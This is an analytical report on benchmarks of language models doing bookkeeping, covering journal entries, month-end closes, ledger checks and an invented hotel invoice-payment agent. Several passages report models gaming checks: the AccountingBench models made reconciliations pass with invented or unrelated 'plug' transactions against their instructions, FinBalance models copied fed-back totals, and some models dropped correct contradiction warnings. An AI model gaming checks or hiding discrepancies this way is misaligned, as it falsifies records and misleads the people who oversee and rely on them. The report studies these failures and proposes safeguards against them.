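Khattab and colleagues started with 118 journal entries that seven organisations had posted for crypto-asset transactions. More than half involved stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. They hid each entry and gave a model the evidence behind it, including the date, the quantity and value of the asset, the direction it moved, the wallets and companies involved, and the history of similar transactions. The model also received the organisation's chart of accounts, which lists every account it can post to, and had to write the complete journal entry.

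The stationery shop had seven accounts, while half of the tasks in this test offered 569 or more. The 118 real entries used only 141 different accounts in total. Most entries have two lines, so the model usually needs one account for the wallet and one that records why the money moved.

The reason can be hard to work out. Suppose Larkfield Labs receives $25,000 in stablecoins from Larkfield Trading, a company in the same group. Larkfield Labs now owes Larkfield Trading the money, so it debits its wallet account and credits a liability called Due to Larkfield Trading.

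| Account credited | Error | Debits | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to Larkfield Trading | none | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Due to Larkfield Ventures, another sister company | commission | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Consulting income | principle | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The third entry would overstate the profit of Larkfield Labs by $25,000. To avoid this error, the model has to identify the sending wallet as a sister company's, not a customer's. In 22 of the 118 tasks, the money moved between two companies in the same group, and in another 42, one company owned both wallets.

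In another 23 tasks, which came from trading on exchanges, the right account depended on the exchange, the direction of the payment and the trading strategy that produced it. Two identical payments could belong in the gain accounts of different strategies.

Khattab and colleagues tested 12 models, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model tried each of the 118 tasks three times, making 4,248 attempts in total. The models could run commands on a computer and used the highest reasoning setting available.

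### Scoring one attempt and the best of three

In 76 of the tasks, each attempt was scored on six weighted pass-or-fail criteria. The other tasks used similar lists.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accounting treatment | 25% |
| Deciding account | 25% |
| Other account | 15% |
| Debit and credit sides | 15% |
| Amounts | 15% |
| Complete entry | 5% |

The deciding account is the one that depends on the main accounting decision. For Larkfield Labs, that account is the liability to its sister company. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged each criterion by comparing the attempt with the entry the organisation had posted. A program then added up the weights.

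To pass, an attempt needed a perfect score and also had to clear seven gates. A program tested six of them without the judge, including whether debits equalled credits and whether the entry had the same structure as the posted one. An attempt failed the seventh, material accounting correctness, if the judge had rejected a criterion that the researchers considered material. Of the 1,917 attempts with perfect scores, 92 failed a gate, and some of these may have been sound accounting. For example, an entry that combined two postings into one with the same net amount would fail on structure.

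Some published results use the best of a model's three attempts, which makes the models look more reliable than they would be in use. The next table shows averages across the 12 models. The single-attempt figures in the last three rows are calculated from the researchers' counts of passes and failures.

| | Single attempts | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| Entry passes completely | 43.0% | 49.8% |
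| Deciding account is right | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| Amounts are right | 95.3% | 97.8% |

The last two rows are only roughly comparable across columns, because the researchers defined a failure slightly differently from the best-of-three measure. Choosing the best attempt also requires the answer key, which a company using a model to keep its books does not have.

Retrying helped little. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of passing, a model would pass at least once in three attempts on about 81% of the tasks (1 − 0.57³). The actual figure was 49.8%, so a model that failed a task once usually failed it every time. Khattab and colleagues do not report whether the model chose the same wrong account each time. If it did, a company could not find the error by running the model again and comparing the answers.

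### Which errors the models made

In the best of three attempts, the models gave the right asset quantity in 100% of cases, the right side of the entry in 98.1% and the right amount in 97.8%, but they chose the right deciding account in only 56.3%. The failures across all 4,248 attempts show the same contrast.

| Failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one line in the wrong account | 2,328 | 54.8% |
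| Wrong deciding account | 1,997 | 47.0% |
| Wrong accounting treatment | 1,073 | 25.3% |
| Wrong amount | 198 | 4.7% |

An attempt can appear in more than one row, but at least 2,328 − 198 = 2,130 attempts had a wrong account and no wrong amount. In 2,141 of the 2,328 attempts with a wrong account, the model wrote the same number of lines as the organisation, so it had usually replaced one account with another rather than left a line out.

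The high accuracy on amounts is a poor measure of the models' arithmetic, because the evidence they received already included the transaction's value, and in most tasks they only had to copy it into two lines. The evidence did not include the right account. The models scored highest on the types of transaction that required the least judgment. They averaged 87.5% on fees, which go to a fee account, but 67.5% on other income and expenses and 68.1% on transfers between companies in a group.

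Errors of treatment are the closest match to errors of principle, because the model misunderstood what kind of transaction it was recording, as when it treats a sister company's money as income. The treatment was wrong in 1,073 attempts and the deciding account was wrong in 1,997, so at least 924 attempts had the right treatment but the wrong account. These look more like errors of commission. Khattab and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a model chose a generic account when the wallet names or earlier transactions pointed to a more specific one.

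The match is loose because the researchers did not sort errors into the textbook classes. A model could mistake a sister company for a supplier and credit the account for unpaid supplier bills instead of the one for debts to sister companies. That is the wrong treatment, but both accounts are liabilities, so a bookkeeper might call it an error of commission. Such an error can still mislead managers. If a model records one trading strategy's gain in another's account, total profit is right but comparisons of the two strategies are wrong.

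A trial balance would not reveal any of these substitutions. Khattab and colleagues report that the models generally produced balanced entries, but not how many entries failed to balance. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what a model does after a balance check fails. *FinBalance* tests this by giving models one chance to revise.

### Replacing every amount with 999.99

The researchers also tested their scoring by damaging correct entries. In one test, they replaced every amount in the organisations' posted entries with 999.99. The Larkfield Labs entry would become a debit of $999.99 to the wallet and a credit of $999.99 to Due to Larkfield Trading. This is an error of original entry, so debits still equal credits.

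The damaged entries passed every check except material accounting correctness. On 92 of the tasks they scored 85%, because the accounts and sides were right and the amounts counted for only 15% of the score. On the 21 tasks that the researchers scored as transfers within a group, amounts counted for 10%, so the entries scored 90%. The highest average score of any model was 77.43%, which is lower than the score of an entry with every amount wrong. A high average score alone would therefore be a poor reason to trust a model with a ledger.

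Khattab and colleagues give no result for the five remaining tasks, which record gains and losses. The balance check would catch this kind of damage in an entry with unequal numbers of debits and credits. With two debits and one credit of $999.99 each, the debits would total $1,999.98 and the credits $999.99.

The gate that caught the damage relied on a judge that had the right answer. A company posting new transactions doesn't have that, but it has the asset's quantity and price. A program can multiply them, get $25,000 and reject $999.99. The program cannot calculate the right account this way. For the Larkfield payment, somebody could check the sister company's ledger, which should show $25,000 due from Larkfield Labs. For a payment from an outside customer, the company may have no second record of which account to use.

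### How far to trust the answer key

The researchers work for Entendre, which sells accounting software for crypto-assets. According to DualEntry, an accounting software company whose product connects to Entendre's, Entendre's agents categorise blockchain transactions and post the journal entries automatically. This is nearly the same job as the test. Low scores for general-purpose models could help Entendre sell its own product, which was not among the 12 systems tested. Outsiders can examine the scoring program and an altered version of the 118 tasks, but not the original records.

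The answer key is also only a record of what each organisation posted, and no independent auditor checked the entries for the test. If a bookkeeper had put a payment in the wrong account, a model that chose the right one would have lost marks. Even without mistakes, two accountants might reasonably choose different accounts from a list of 569, particularly for crypto-assets. Khattab and colleagues cite research showing that American public companies accounted for crypto-assets in widely varying ways between 2013 and 2022.

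The 56.3% therefore measures agreement with the organisation's own practice. This is worth measuring, since a company wants similar transactions in the same account every month, but it is not the same as correctness. The researchers do not report how often an experienced accountant, given the same evidence, would choose the posted account, which would help in interpreting the score.

Errors by the judge matter less for the main finding. Khattab and colleagues do not compare GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of human graders, so the average scores could be somewhat off. But a program calculated the 56.3% and 97.8% by comparing entries directly, and the judge only influenced which of the three attempts counted as the best. The 41.5-point gap is far too large for that influence to explain.

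The ranking of the models is less certain, because the researchers give no margins of error and the top nine models' average scores are within 2.1 points of one another.

### Month-end work in APEX-Accounting

Writing a journal entry for one transaction is a small part of an accountant's job. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, such as reconciling accounts, posting invoices and explaining why costs had exceeded a budget. Mercor, which sells tests and training data written by professionals, built the benchmark with the financial software company Ramp. Ramp also has a commercial interest, because it makes an AI product for accountants called Stack (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*).

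The July 2026 version has 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. Accountants wrote the tasks, the reference answers and an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria per task. The instructions are short and usually don't say which files to use, so a model has to find the relevant files itself, an average of 7.5 per task.

Nine models each tried every task eight times. Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average over three of its eight attempts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met every criterion in at least one attempt on 21.5% of the tasks, the highest share of any model. No model met every criterion in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks, and on 93 of the 160 tasks, no attempt by any model did.

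These results probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose hard tasks. They began with 599 and kept the companies on which three strong models had scored worst. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a later version with 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%, averaged over four attempts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* attributes that score to Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 about a point behind. Mercor changed the set of tasks, so the rise from 56.4% doesn't measure progress on the same work.

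The answer key is better than the one for crypto-assets. Independent accountants re-solved 20 of the tasks from the same files, and their answers differed from the official one on one task. Benchek and colleagues also found that their language-model judge, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria.

### Mistakes of reasoning in the month-end tasks

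To find out why models failed, Benchek and colleagues worked with accountants on a list of 39 kinds of failure. They then had a language model label each of 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models.

| Kind of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Drawing the wrong conclusion from information that isn't numerical | 22 |
| Filtering, combining or otherwise processing data by the wrong method | 16 |
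| Dropping or contradicting an earlier correct result | 7 |
| Misapplying an if–then rule | 5 |
| Failing to link information from several sources | 3 |
| Missing relevant information | 10 |
| Not following instructions | 8 |
| Poor planning or failing to correct a mistake | 3 |

The first five rows are failures of reasoning and make up 53 of the 74 attempts. The list also had a category for incorrect calculations, but no attempts fell into it. This fits the finding that models working on crypto-assets rarely got an amount wrong, though amounts in the month-end tasks were often less reliable. A model can calculate correctly from the wrong figures. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of room nights but wrongly subtracted the out-of-order rooms from it.

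Posting the result of such a calculation is another error of original entry. On a task about moving finished goods out of work in progress, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same wrong cost difference because they took it from the same unsuitable source. Two models can therefore produce the same wrong figure, just as two punched-card operators can copy the same mistake from one form.

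Other failures concerned whether an entry should exist at all. Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, because it treated a report by a programme director as the donor's written permission. The entry would move $15,000 from restricted to unrestricted funds and would balance, so somebody would have to ask for the donor's letter to find the mistake.

These cases are only indirect evidence about balance checks. Benchek and colleagues graded the model's final message in each task and do not report how many of its entries balanced. Only 26 of the 160 tasks were mainly about posting transactions. The 74 labelled attempts come from the low end of the three models' results, so their proportions may not hold for mistakes in general.

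### Two records that agreed at zero

In one published example, a reconciliation passed despite a large error. The example comes from an eleventh invented company, a law firm, whose tasks Mercor released as a public sample. The firm pays some costs on behalf of clients and expects to get the money back. It should record these costs as an asset in account 1300 and list them in a separate ledger. The task was to compare the ledger with the account and check that the firm had classified its costs correctly.

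Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger and the account agreed, since both had a balance of $0.00. It checked several related balances, found a labelling mistake affecting $2,950 and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment, subject to a review of some records kept elsewhere. But the firm had paid $23,500 to temporary lawyers for one client's case and recorded it as an expense in account 5000 instead of putting it in account 1300. This was an error of principle in the opposite direction from WorldCom's, and it understated the firm's profit by $23,500.

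| | As recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Account 1300, costs to recover from clients | $0 | $23,500 |
| Separate ledger of those costs | $0 | $23,500 |
| Difference between the two | $0 | $0 |
| Lawyers' fees for the case in account 5000 | $23,500 | $0 |

The reconciliation could not show the mistake because the $23,500 was missing from both records. Muse Spark 1.1 had opened the lawyers' bills but not the addendum that authorised the firm to recover the cost. Benchek and colleagues classify this mainly as a failure to gather information. They also fault the model for taking the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing from the account. To find the error, an accountant would have to check whether the client had agreed to repay each bill in account 5000.

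## What language models do when a ledger check fails

A journal entry in the wrong account usually passes a balance check, so nothing prompts the model that wrote it to look again. When a mistake does make a check fail, a company can use the check as an alarm, by sending the result to someone else to look for the cause, or as a target, by letting whoever did the work revise it until the check passes. *FinBalance* and an earlier test called AccountingBench both used a check as a target for language models. The models often passed, but not always by correcting a mistake.

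### The reported and the replayed balance sheet

For each task in *FinBalance*, a model receives a month, quarter or year of paperwork from an invented business. The paperwork includes documents such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, along with an opening trial balance, a list of accounts and some irrelevant papers. The model must write the journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, and report the closing balance sheet. If the documents contradict each other, it must instead say so and choose the kind of contradiction from a list of 23.

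The researchers planted a contradiction in 230 of the main test's 710 bundles, ten for each kind of contradiction. In one, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired and another document gives California's tax rate as 8.25%. The right answer is to name the contradiction and produce no entries or balance sheet.

The other 480 bundles are consistent, and the researchers scored the balance sheets for them in two ways. The reported score is the share of bundles for which the model wrote a correct balance sheet. For the replayed score, a program instead adds the model's journal entries to the opening balances and checks whether the result is correct. For both scores, all five sections of the balance sheet, such as current assets and equity, must be correct to within a cent.

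| Model | Reported score | Replayed score | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 | 94% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 | 53% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 | 91% |

Four of the models often wrote entries with the right accounts and amounts, then reported a balance sheet that did not follow from them.

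Agreement between the reported and replayed balance sheets is weak evidence that they are correct. Grok-4.3 wrote only 40% as many entries as the tasks required, so its balance sheets tended to follow from incomplete entries. GPT-5 was the most consistent model, but more than half of its balance sheets were wrong. Stronger models than these six are now available, so the gaps may be smaller today.

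### One chance to revise

Prompts that told Gemini 3 Flash to follow a set procedure or check its own work changed its reported score by at most 2.5 points. When the researchers offered tools such as a calculator, the model rarely used them. They therefore tried running the check themselves and sending the result back to the model.

They did this on a smaller set of 143 bundles, 120 of them consistent and 23 with a contradiction. After the model answered, a program replayed its entries and compared the result with the balance sheet it had reported. If the figures for a section differed, the program returned both figures and the difference. For example, it might tell the model that it had reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, a difference of −$2,800. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. The program did not use the correct answers or point to any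 particular entry.

The reported score rose by 30 to 33 points in all three models the researchers tested this way (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5). Gemini's score rose by 32.5 points, or 39 of the 120 consistent bundles.

Most of that gain probably required no accounting. In 45 bundles, Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong. One revision corrected 38 of them, close to the whole gain of 39. The figures the program calculated from those entries were also right, so the model could succeed by copying them. Asking Gemini for three answers and using the ledger to choose among them corrected only 13 of the 45.

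A company would not need a model for this step, because accounting software calculates a balance sheet directly from the ledger and would have got all 45 right. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether a model can use a failed check to find a mistake in its entries. A model with wrong entries can pass in the same way, by copying totals that are also wrong.

### Contradictions that the models stopped naming

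The same feedback made the models worse at naming contradictions. The researchers report the declines as percentages, but the smaller set has only 23 contradictory bundles, so each one accounts for more than four percentage points.

| Model | Fall in points | Net bundles lost, out of 23 | Chance of losing that many and gaining none, if a loss and a gain were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 3 | 1 in 8 |
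| Qwen 3 235B | 17 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 |

The researchers say Gemini's fall is not significant. On this rough calculation, Qwen's could also be due to chance, but Haiku's could not. A further experiment suggests that Gemini's fall may be real too. When Gemini had two chances to revise, its gain on consistent bundles grew from 39 to 43, but its loss on contradictory ones grew from 3 to 5.

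The researchers attribute the falls to the feedback a model receives when its first answer misses the contradiction. The feedback gives differences between balance sheets, which direct the model towards making the figures agree, with no hint that the documents themselves might be at fault. This could explain why a model that missed a contradiction did not find it on the second attempt.

Contradictions that the model missed without feedback cannot explain why the score fell, because those bundles already counted as failures. The score falls only if the model names a contradiction correctly without feedback but misnames it or fails to name it with feedback. To lose 12, Haiku must have correctly named at least 12 of the 23 without feedback.

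Models may have withdrawn a correct answer. The correct answer to a contradictory bundle has no entries and no balance sheet. With no entries to replay, the program would get the opening balance sheet, which differs from a blank one in every section that has a balance. A model that had answered correctly would then receive a message listing large differences. The researchers mention no exemption for such answers when they describe the program, although their explanation would also fit a program that had one.

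A model could also have kept its warning but changed the label, and a warning that names the wrong kind of contradiction counts as a miss. On the main test, the six models noticed some contradiction in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts but named the right kind in only 994. An accountant who reviewed the smaller set confirmed that all 23 contradictions were real, but found the assigned label a loose fit for three of them.

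Finally, the first answers in the feedback run may have differed from those in the run without feedback. Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers note that their margins of error do not cover this. But ordinary variation is unlikely to account for 12 bundles out of 23. The researchers have released the models' raw answers, so comparing Haiku's first and second answers could show which of these happened.

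### Right amounts, wrong documents

Gemini also cited the wrong documents in 52% of the entries that had the right accounts and amount, an error the ledger feedback could not correct.

In one bundle, a manufacturer buys materials for £37,480.16 and records the debt as $49,601.24, at that day's exchange rate. The pound rises before the manufacturer pays, so the payment costs $51,422.78 and the manufacturer records a loss of $1,821.54. The purchase entry should cite the supplier's invoice and the exchange rate notice. If a model cites the bank statement instead, every account balance stays the same. The ledger's totals don't include citations, just as the totals in a payment file don't include account numbers, so neither a trial balance nor a replay of the entries can detect a wrong citation.

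A stronger instruction to cite carefully reduced the share of wrong citations by only 1.4 points, while removing all the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. The main difficulty was therefore choosing between documents rather than remembering to cite them.

The 52% includes some minor faults, because the list of documents had to match the official one exactly. An entry that cited the invoice but left out the exchange-rate notice would count as wrong. When two finance professionals independently judged the official citations for 25 bundles, they gave the same rating to 72% of them, though neither rejected any.

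Wrong citations still matter, because a reviewer uses them to trace ledger entries to outside evidence. WorldCom's internal auditors exposed its false assets partly by asking for documents that did not exist. A program could do part of this work by checking whether each entry's amount appears in a document that the entry cites. The exchange-rate notice contains the figure $49,601.24, while the bank statement shows the payment of $51,422.78. This check would miss a citation to the wrong document if that document contained the right amount, and it would wrongly flag amounts that the bookkeeper had to calculate.

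### A year of monthly closes

*FinBalance* tests one period at a time, with one or two revisions. AccountingBench, which the New York research group Penrose published in the summer of 2025, asked models to keep a real software company's books for a year and close them every month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's main results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

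Mistakes accumulate because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. According to Public Accountant, the models sometimes put transactions in the wrong category or recorded them before working out what they were. They then struggled to correct the entries and eventually gave up. In *AI In Accounting*, an accounting firm's summary of the test, Lee adds that some models could not close even one month and that models tended to fall back on cash accounting, which records income when the money arrives.

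If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription, the company should record $1,000 of revenue for January and an $11,000 liability for the 11 months of service it still owes. A model that falls back on cash accounting would record all $12,000 as January revenue. The bank balance rises by $12,000 either way, so comparing the ledger with the bank statement would not reveal the error.

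The models nevertheless passed the monthly reconciliation checks consistently. According to Penrose's explanation, quoted by commenters on Hacker News, they could pass by using plugs, either inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this, but wrote that the instructions "are lost in the interest of making forward progress".

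An invented example shows what a plug does. At the end of March, a company's bank statement shows a balance of $85,540, but its ledger shows $84,300 because nobody has recorded a customer's payment of $1,240.

| What the model does | Bank balance in the ledger | Agrees with the statement? | What is wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the customer's payment and records it | 85,540 | yes | Nothing |
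| Invents a cash sale of $1,240 | 85,540 | yes | Revenue is $1,240 too high, and the customer still appears to owe $1,240 |
| Moves $1,240 of April receipts into March | 85,540 | yes | The customer still appears to owe $1,240, and the difference returns in April |

The reconciliation gives the same result in all three cases. The $1,240 difference was evidence of a missing payment. A plug removes that evidence, so somebody would have to notice the false sale or the misplaced receipts instead.

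Unrelated transactions that add up to the right amount can be easy to find. Suppose April has 30 small receipts totalling $2,400. There are 2³⁰, or more than a billion, ways to choose some of them, but only 240,001 possible totals in cents from zero to $2,400, so on average more than 4,000 selections produce each total. Unless the amounts follow a very regular pattern, a computer can almost always find a selection that comes to $1,240.00, whatever caused the difference. The match is therefore no evidence that those receipts belong in March. According to a list of their tools on frontpage, the AccountingBench models could write and run their own Python programs, so they could have searched this way, but neither the commenters nor Public Accountant report that any did.

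People do the same under similar pressure. A commenter on frontpage says it is really common for bookkeepers to create transactions to make the books reconcile, but this is only an anecdote. Firmer evidence comes from the Post Office, where some subpostmasters declared cash they did not have so that their branches could start a new period.

AccountingBench used a real company's records, which makes it more realistic than *FinBalance*, but it covers only one company and uses one human accountant's books as the standard. Neither the commenters nor Public Accountant reports how often models used plugs. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them.

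Nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 a year of raw data from his firm's only bank account and only payment-processing account, and asking it to prepare the figures for his accountant. Those books are much simpler than Penrose's. Benchek and colleagues tested newer models on harder tasks, but each task uses a snapshot of an invented company at the end of one month, so mistakes cannot build up over a year. They also removed 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification, so their benchmark gives no direct evidence on whether a current model would stop at a difference it could not explain.

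### Alarm or target

A commenter on frontpage argues that if software can easily test strict requirements, letting a model produce answers until one passes takes less effort than having a person supervise it. Using the check as a target in this way is sound when only correct work can pass, and it saves people from trivial corrections. Gemini's gap of 31 points on the 480 consistent bundles means that in at least 150 of them, its entries were right but its balance sheet did not follow from them. Using the check as an alarm would have sent all of these to a person, who would have found only addition errors.

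Problems arise when a model can pass a check with a wrong answer. If the entries are correct, only the correct balance sheet agrees with them. A bank reconciliation is a much looser check, because any set of entries that adds up to the difference will remove it. Benchek and colleagues describe a related mistake in which Muse Spark 1.1 worked out a correct allocation and then rescaled the weights it was based on. Rescaled weights always add up to 100%, so a check of their sum would pass whether or not the model should have changed them.

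The case for raising an alarm is clearest when documents contradict each other, because no revision of the entries can resolve the contradiction. Somebody has to ask the customer for a valid exemption certificate or charge the tax. But whoever receives the alarm has to investigate it with an open mind, which the Post Office often failed to do with Horizon's shortfalls.

A company can also run some checks on the documents before a model processes them. In the main test, the six models reported the contradiction in 98% of attempts when a bank statement's closing balance did not fit its transactions, but in only 60% when an invoice's subtotal, tax and total did not add up. A program that reads the three figures correctly would catch every such invoice and could send it to a person instead of relying on a model to report the discrepancy.

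Companies can use a ledger check as both an alarm and a target if the model cannot erase the alarm while working towards the target. A program could save the model's first answer, including any warning in it, even if the model later drops the warning. This would also be useful outside ledger feedback, because Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that correctly identify a discrepancy early in a task and then omit it from the final journal entry.

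A suspense account does a similar job for a difference that the model cannot explain. In the March example, the model could close the month and leave the $1,240 in Suspense until somebody found the customer's payment. The company could require a document and a person's approval for every entry that reduces the balance, to stop the model from clearing the account with another plug.

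## Which agent errors these checks expose and which they miss

A check exposes an error only if the error makes it fail, whether a company uses the check as an alarm or as a target. The easiest way to compare the controls is to run them all on one small job, in which an AI agent reads, records and pays supplier invoices.

### Five invoices and five checks

Suppose a hotel in Ghent gives an agent scans of five invoices.

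| Supplier | Invoice number | What the hotel bought | Expense account | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeters Laundry | 50417 | Washing of sheets and towels | Laundry | €1,320 |
| Claes Heating | 2291 | Boiler repair | Repairs | €1,890 |
| Vinck Wines | 7730 | Wine | Food and drink | €685 |
| Maes Print | 1186 | Brochures | Advertising | €420 |
| Aerts Bakery | 30952 | Bread | Food and drink | €385 |

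The agent writes one row for each invoice, with the supplier, IBAN, invoice number, amount and expense account. Four of the suppliers are on the hotel's supplier list, which contains their IBANs. Vinck Wines is new, so the agent copies its IBAN from the invoice. The accounting software turns each row into a journal entry that debits the expense account and credits Bank, and the agent uses the same row to send the payment.

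The hotel has five checks:

- **Balance.** The accounting software tests whether total debits equal total credits.
- **Check digits.** The payment system tests each IBAN with the modulus 97 rule.
- **Batch total.** Before the agent starts, the hotel's manager counts the paper invoices and adds them up on a calculator, which gives 5 and €4,700. She compares these figures with the count and total on the bank's payment screen.
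- **Bank reconciliation.** A program matches the payments in the ledger with those on the bank statement.
- **Source comparison.** A bookkeeper reads each invoice and then compares it with the agent's row, field by field.

### Eight errors

The table shows how each check would respond to eight errors, one at a time, if the hotel ran no other checks.

| What the agent does | Balance | Check digits | Batch total | Bank reconciliation | Source comparison |
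|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopies a digit of Vinck Wines's IBAN | passes | **fails** | passes | passes | **fails** |
| Invents an invoice number for Aerts Bakery | passes | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| Skips the Maes Print invoice | passes | passes | **fails** | passes | **fails** |
| Pays Peeters Laundry twice | passes | passes | **fails** | **fails** | passes |
| Records and pays Maes Paints instead of Maes Print | passes | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
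| Records the boiler repair as heating fuel | passes | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |
| Reads €1,890 as €1,980 | passes | passes | **fails** | passes | **fails** |
| Reads €1,890 as €1,980 and €1,320 as €1,230 | passes | passes | passes | passes | **fails** |

The balance check passes every time, because the accounting software writes one amount to both sides of each entry.

The check digits expose only the miscopied IBAN. Suppose Vinck Wines has the Belgian specimen number, BE68 5390 0754 7034, and the agent types 7084 at the end. The remainder after dividing by 97 is then 90 instead of 1. Without this test, the payment would go out, and reconciliation would pass because the ledger and the statement would both show €685 leaving the account. If no such account existed, the hotel would find out when the bank returned the money.

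The batch total exposes three errors. The bank's screen shows four payments totalling €4,280 after the skipped invoice, six totalling €6,020 after the duplicate, and five totalling €4,790 after the misreading. It misses the two offsetting misreadings because they leave the total at €4,700. The skipped invoice and the misreading show up only because the manager took her figure from the paper rather than from the agent's rows.

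The duplicate payment is the only error that the source comparison misses. The agent's first request to the bank timed out, so the agent sent it again but recorded only one payment. The invoice and the agent's row agree, and the bookkeeper doesn't look at the bank statement. Reconciliation finds the extra €1,320 because the bank shows two payments and the ledger shows one. If the agent had recorded both, reconciliation would pass too, and only the batch total would fail.

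The bookkeeper finds the skipped invoice because she starts with the invoices. If she started with the agent's rows and looked for the invoice behind each one, she would find that all four rows were correct and miss the skipped invoice. WorldCom's outside auditors had the opposite problem. They started with the paperwork, so they missed assets that had none.

She may also miss the wrong expense category. The invoice is for a boiler repair by Claes Heating but doesn't name an account, so she has to know how the hotel classifies its costs to spot the error. The bank's payee-name check wouldn't help with Maes Paints either, because the agent took the name and the IBAN from the same line of the supplier list.

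An invented invoice number does no harm at first, since Aerts Bakery gets the right amount. But if the bakery sends the invoice again, a check for repeated invoice numbers will miss the duplicate, and the hotel may pay twice. If the bakery put a check digit in its invoice numbers, the hotel's software could reject about nine in ten numbers invented at random.

### One reading behind two records

If an agent misreads an invoice amount, reconciliation misses the error because the ledger and the bank statement both depend on that one reading. If the first copy of an amount is wrong with probability *p*, and the second copy then contains the same mistake with probability *s*, comparing the copies misses an error in *p* × *s* of all amounts.

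Suppose two clerks read the same invoices separately and each misreads 1 amount in 100. If the second clerk repeats the first one's mistake 1 time in 100, comparing their records misses an error in 1 amount in 10,000. If an agent that misreads as often writes both records from one reading, every misreading appears in both, so the comparison misses an error in 1 amount in 100.

The hotel could lower *s* by having a second model read the invoices separately, but how much this helps depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among models with the same developer or architecture, and among more accurate models. When one Llama model and another built on it were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

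In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. All the models were wrong on only 1.6%, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had disagreed with it. A company could ask a person whenever the models disagree, though with 15 models that would happen very often.

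Other evidence suggests models' mistakes differ more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when grading the work of AI agents. On average, the models' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

The legal study tested whether models that had both failed chose the same wrong answer, while the grading study measured how often models failed on the same items. A multiple-choice question has few wrong options, so some agreement is due to chance. But an invoice amount can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two models that misread it at random would rarely agree. They are more likely to agree when something on the page misleads both, such as a subtotal printed more prominently than the amount due.

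### Miscopied and invented identifiers

Check digits were designed to catch mistakes people make when copying numbers. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains why language models make these mistakes too. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often needs several tokens for one long number. If it gets each token wrong with probability ε, the chance that it copies T tokens without a mistake is about (1 − ε)ᵀ.

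As an invented example, suppose ε is 1 error per 10,000 tokens and an IBAN takes ten tokens. The model would copy 99.9% of IBANs correctly, but it would still get two or three wrong over 2,395 payments, the number that Coupa's agent prepared in five weeks. It would copy a 10,000-token table without error only 37% of the time. An agent can therefore pass a short trial and still make mistakes in daily use.

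*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested models on copying text from images of pages, much as the hotel's agent does with scans. Many of the models' mistakes were in long runs of digits, where they repeated a sequence, miscounted zeros or swapped digits. An IBAN's fixed length and check digits protect it well against all three errors, but an amount or an ordinary invoice number has neither.

Models have particular trouble copying repetitive text. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tested whether models could copy strings of letters exactly. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 112 strings, all made up of repeated letters, but always returned something for random strings. A program can easily detect an empty reply. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model had to copy a sequence into a tool, a program it can call. Beyond a few hundred repeated items, the copy was wrong and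 nothing indicated the error.

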